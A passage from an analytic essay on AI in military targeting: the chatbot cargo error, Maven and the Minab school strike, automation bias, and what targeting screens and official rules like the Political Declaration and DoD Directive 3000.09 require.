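Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air when officials "dug deeper into the report" (CNN, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'*, 2026). They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

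In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who passed on a machine's mistake, but we don't know whether the manifest was clear enough for the analyst to notice it. Defense One (2026) reports research at Wharton, a business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

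The term fits the commanders less well. They received what looked like an ordinary report from a human analyst, so any wariness they had about machines did not affect how they judged it. A commander who shared the Israeli soldiers' preference for human officers would have trusted this report more than a page copied from the chatbot.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. A one-line note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted someone to look sooner. Printing the manifest entry beside the chatbot's interpretation would have been better still, because a specialist could have compared the two.

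It would be useful to know why the officials looked again. If a routine review before any boarding caught the error, the safeguards worked, though uncomfortably late. If someone only had a hunch, the next false report may get through. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

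### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, uses information from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters, says the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media, in *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), that it uses more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and about 5,000 afterwards.

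O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the humans may be unable to keep up.

A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long officers had to check each target, because many people can work at once and staff can prepare fixed targets such as bases long before a war. If a proper check takes half an hour, a thousand targets need 500 hours of work, which 42 officers could do in one 12-hour shift. If the program's output rises to 5,000 and the number of officers stays the same, they have six minutes for each target. Faster target production leaves time for proper checks only if the military adds reviewers at the same rate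 or checks some targets much more carefully than others. Israeli officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name, far less than the six minutes in this example.

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. Military Times, citing CNN's sources, reports preliminary findings that US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military systems that did not share information with one another.

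How much AI contributed to the Minab school strike is still in dispute. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October, when the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) makes a weaker claim in its text than in its title, listing overreliance on AI as one contributing cause along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

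These accounts are compatible because a human agency can fail to update a record, a program can base a recommendation on it, and an officer can approve the recommendation without seeing how old the record is. Blaming the human or the machine doesn't settle what the officer's screen should have shown.

Maven's longer record is no more reassuring. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found no evidence that the system's early use in Somalia had reduced harm. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven doesn't show that Maven caused it, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI targeting protects civilians.

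### One recommendation, item by item

In this invented example, a program recommends that an officer strike a two-storey building beside a naval base. It identifies the building as a barracks with 94% confidence and predicts two civilian deaths. But the navy gave up the building three years ago, and it is now a clinic. The table shows what else the officer's screen could contain.

| Item | What lets her check | What only reassures her |
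|---|---|---|
| **Sources and their age** | The latest image, dated four years ago | "Confirmed by three sources", when all three repeat one old report |
| **Conflicting evidence** | An analyst's note that patients use the building | "No conflicts found", when the program searched only one database |
| **Confidence** | A tested figure that falls when the data are old | 94%, calculated as if the image were from today |
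| **Tested error rate** | Separate rates for fresh and old data | One overall rate from exercises with fresh data |
| **Civilian-harm estimate** | The assumed use of the building, with the time of day and the weapon | "Two deaths" |

The date on the image is the easiest useful item to include. It doesn't prove that the building is a clinic, but it gives the officer a reason to ask for a new picture, which could settle the question. The analyst's note is more useful, because with it she knows what to look for. But the program has to be able to find the note, and at Minab the note and the target list were apparently in systems that weren't connected. So the screen should show where the program searched for contrary evidence and what it found.

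An explanation of how the program reached its answer would help much less here. It might highlight the building's shape, the fence and the parked trucks in the old image. Those are good reasons to call a building a barracks, and four years ago that answer would have been correct. As with the used car whose mileage someone had mistyped, the explanation describes the program accurately but doesn't help anyone spot bad data.

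The confidence figure has the same weakness. A program may report 94% confidence in what an image shows without any information about whether the scene has changed since the image was taken.

A testing record can't show whether the recommendation for a particular building is wrong, but combined with the age of the data it could help the officer decide which recommendations to check first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 12 of the 20 are among the 100 based on images more than two years old. At half an hour each, checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours. Checking those 100 would take 50 hours and could catch 12 of the 20 mistakes. The other eight would get through, so this helps the officer use limited time but doesn't guarantee that the recommendation for any particular building is right.

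The civilian-harm estimate deserves the most suspicion because it often depends on the same target identification it appears to check. If the program mistakes a clinic for a barracks with three civilian cleaners, and assumes that the weapon kills 60% of the people inside, it will predict about two civilian deaths. If the clinic holds 40 patients and staff, the weapon would kill 24 of them. An officer who takes the low estimate as confirmation of the target is relying on the same error twice. If she can see the assumption "barracks, three civilians", she can at least question it.

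The same applies to recommendations from human analysts. A person can copy an old coordinate into a target folder as easily as a program can, and an analyst's signature reassures officers without letting them check the recommendation. If only the program's recommendations carried dates and contrary notes, officers might well become stricter with the program but keep trusting their colleagues, for no good reason. Using the same sheet for both would make comparisons of their error rates fairer.

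### Whether commanders need reasons

The law of war requires three kinds of judgement from an attacker, set out most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts much of its content as customary law.

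The best argument for explanations rests on these rules. A building counts as a military objective because of what it contributes to the enemy's military action in the circumstances at the time. A commander who sees only a score cannot say what that contribution is, and she cannot weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage that nobody has described to her. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A similar requirement seems natural for software whose recommendations a commander adopts as her own.

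The reply is that the law requires reasons about the target, and a commander can have those without an explanation of the program. Pilots use radar without knowing how it filters out noise. If a program flags a building and an analyst then establishes from fresh images and intercepted calls that it is a headquarters, the commander has all the reasons the law requires, even if nobody can explain why the program flagged it. This seems right to me, but it assumes that somebody actually does the analyst's check. If the program's output is the only basis for a strike, the commander has no reasons about the target unless the output includes them.

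In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explainability is valuable mainly to the people who design systems and find faults in them, and much less important to those who use them in combat. He thinks users need good human-machine teaming, which in practice means training with a system until they know what it does well and where it fails. He warns that explanations could even undermine this by making people feel that an explainable system is less likely to be mistaken.

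The Patriot cases support Wood in one respect. A crew with a minute to decide can't study an explanation, so any safeguard has to be in place before the alarm. The crew would have learned more from experience with the system's false alarms than from a list of the features that had triggered this one. The experiments on hiring and on language models also support Wood's warning, because explanations seldom helped people reject wrong advice and sometimes made them more willing to accept it.

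The Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system. If trainers overrate a program, the crews they train will too. Learning from experience also requires feedback, which is often poor in war. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out, especially if everyone who could have told her is dead. Testing a program on well-kept data doesn't show how reliable it will be with a neglected database in an actual war. Practice with Maven would not have shown an officer that one particular building in Minab was a school.

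Part of the disagreement comes from the variety of systems. An air-defence crew with a minute to act has to rely mostly on testing, training and strict limits on when the system may fire. A targeting staff that prepares a list of fixed buildings weeks ahead has time to read evidence, so the case for relying on training instead is weak. Hard cases, such as a vehicle that will leave in ten minutes, lie in between. In those cases, the officer could check the date of the last sighting and any contrary report, and leave the rest of the evidence to a colleague with more time.

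### What official texts require

The document that addresses reliance most directly is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It says states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for rigorous testing, and for methods, data sources and documentation that relevant defence personnel can understand and audit.

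The declaration isn't legally binding. Its transparency requirement covers "relevant" personnel, who might be engineers or auditors rather than the officer with six minutes to decide. A state could comply by keeping thorough documentation that nobody consults during an operation. The declaration doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although the Vincennes case shows that people can also die when a crew disregards a machine's correct data.

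The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions and train operators and commanders in the weapons' capabilities and limits. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". This requirement covers operating the weapon, so a crew could understand the controls and still not know why the system had classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

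The directive also governs weapon systems, so it arguably does not cover a program like Maven, which proposes targets for others to strike. Software that recommends many targets may therefore face less specific rules than a single missile that can choose between targets. Schuler notes that the Pentagon still has responsible-AI principles, which require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, with AI support from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

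UN talks on autonomous weapons have the same gap. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration and area of an autonomous weapon's operation and give its operators appropriate training and instructions. Drafts that the chair circulated in 2024 and 2025 also dealt with automation bias. The group's mandate was to prepare elements of an instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Even a strong agreement would concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but at Minab, if Petraeus is right, a human made the decision.

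Practice has changed faster than the texts. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. A second review could catch an outdated image if the program searches for newer ones or checks public maps for schools and clinics. If it only rereads the same database, it will again identify the site as a barracks, and the officer will see a recommendation marked as checked twice.
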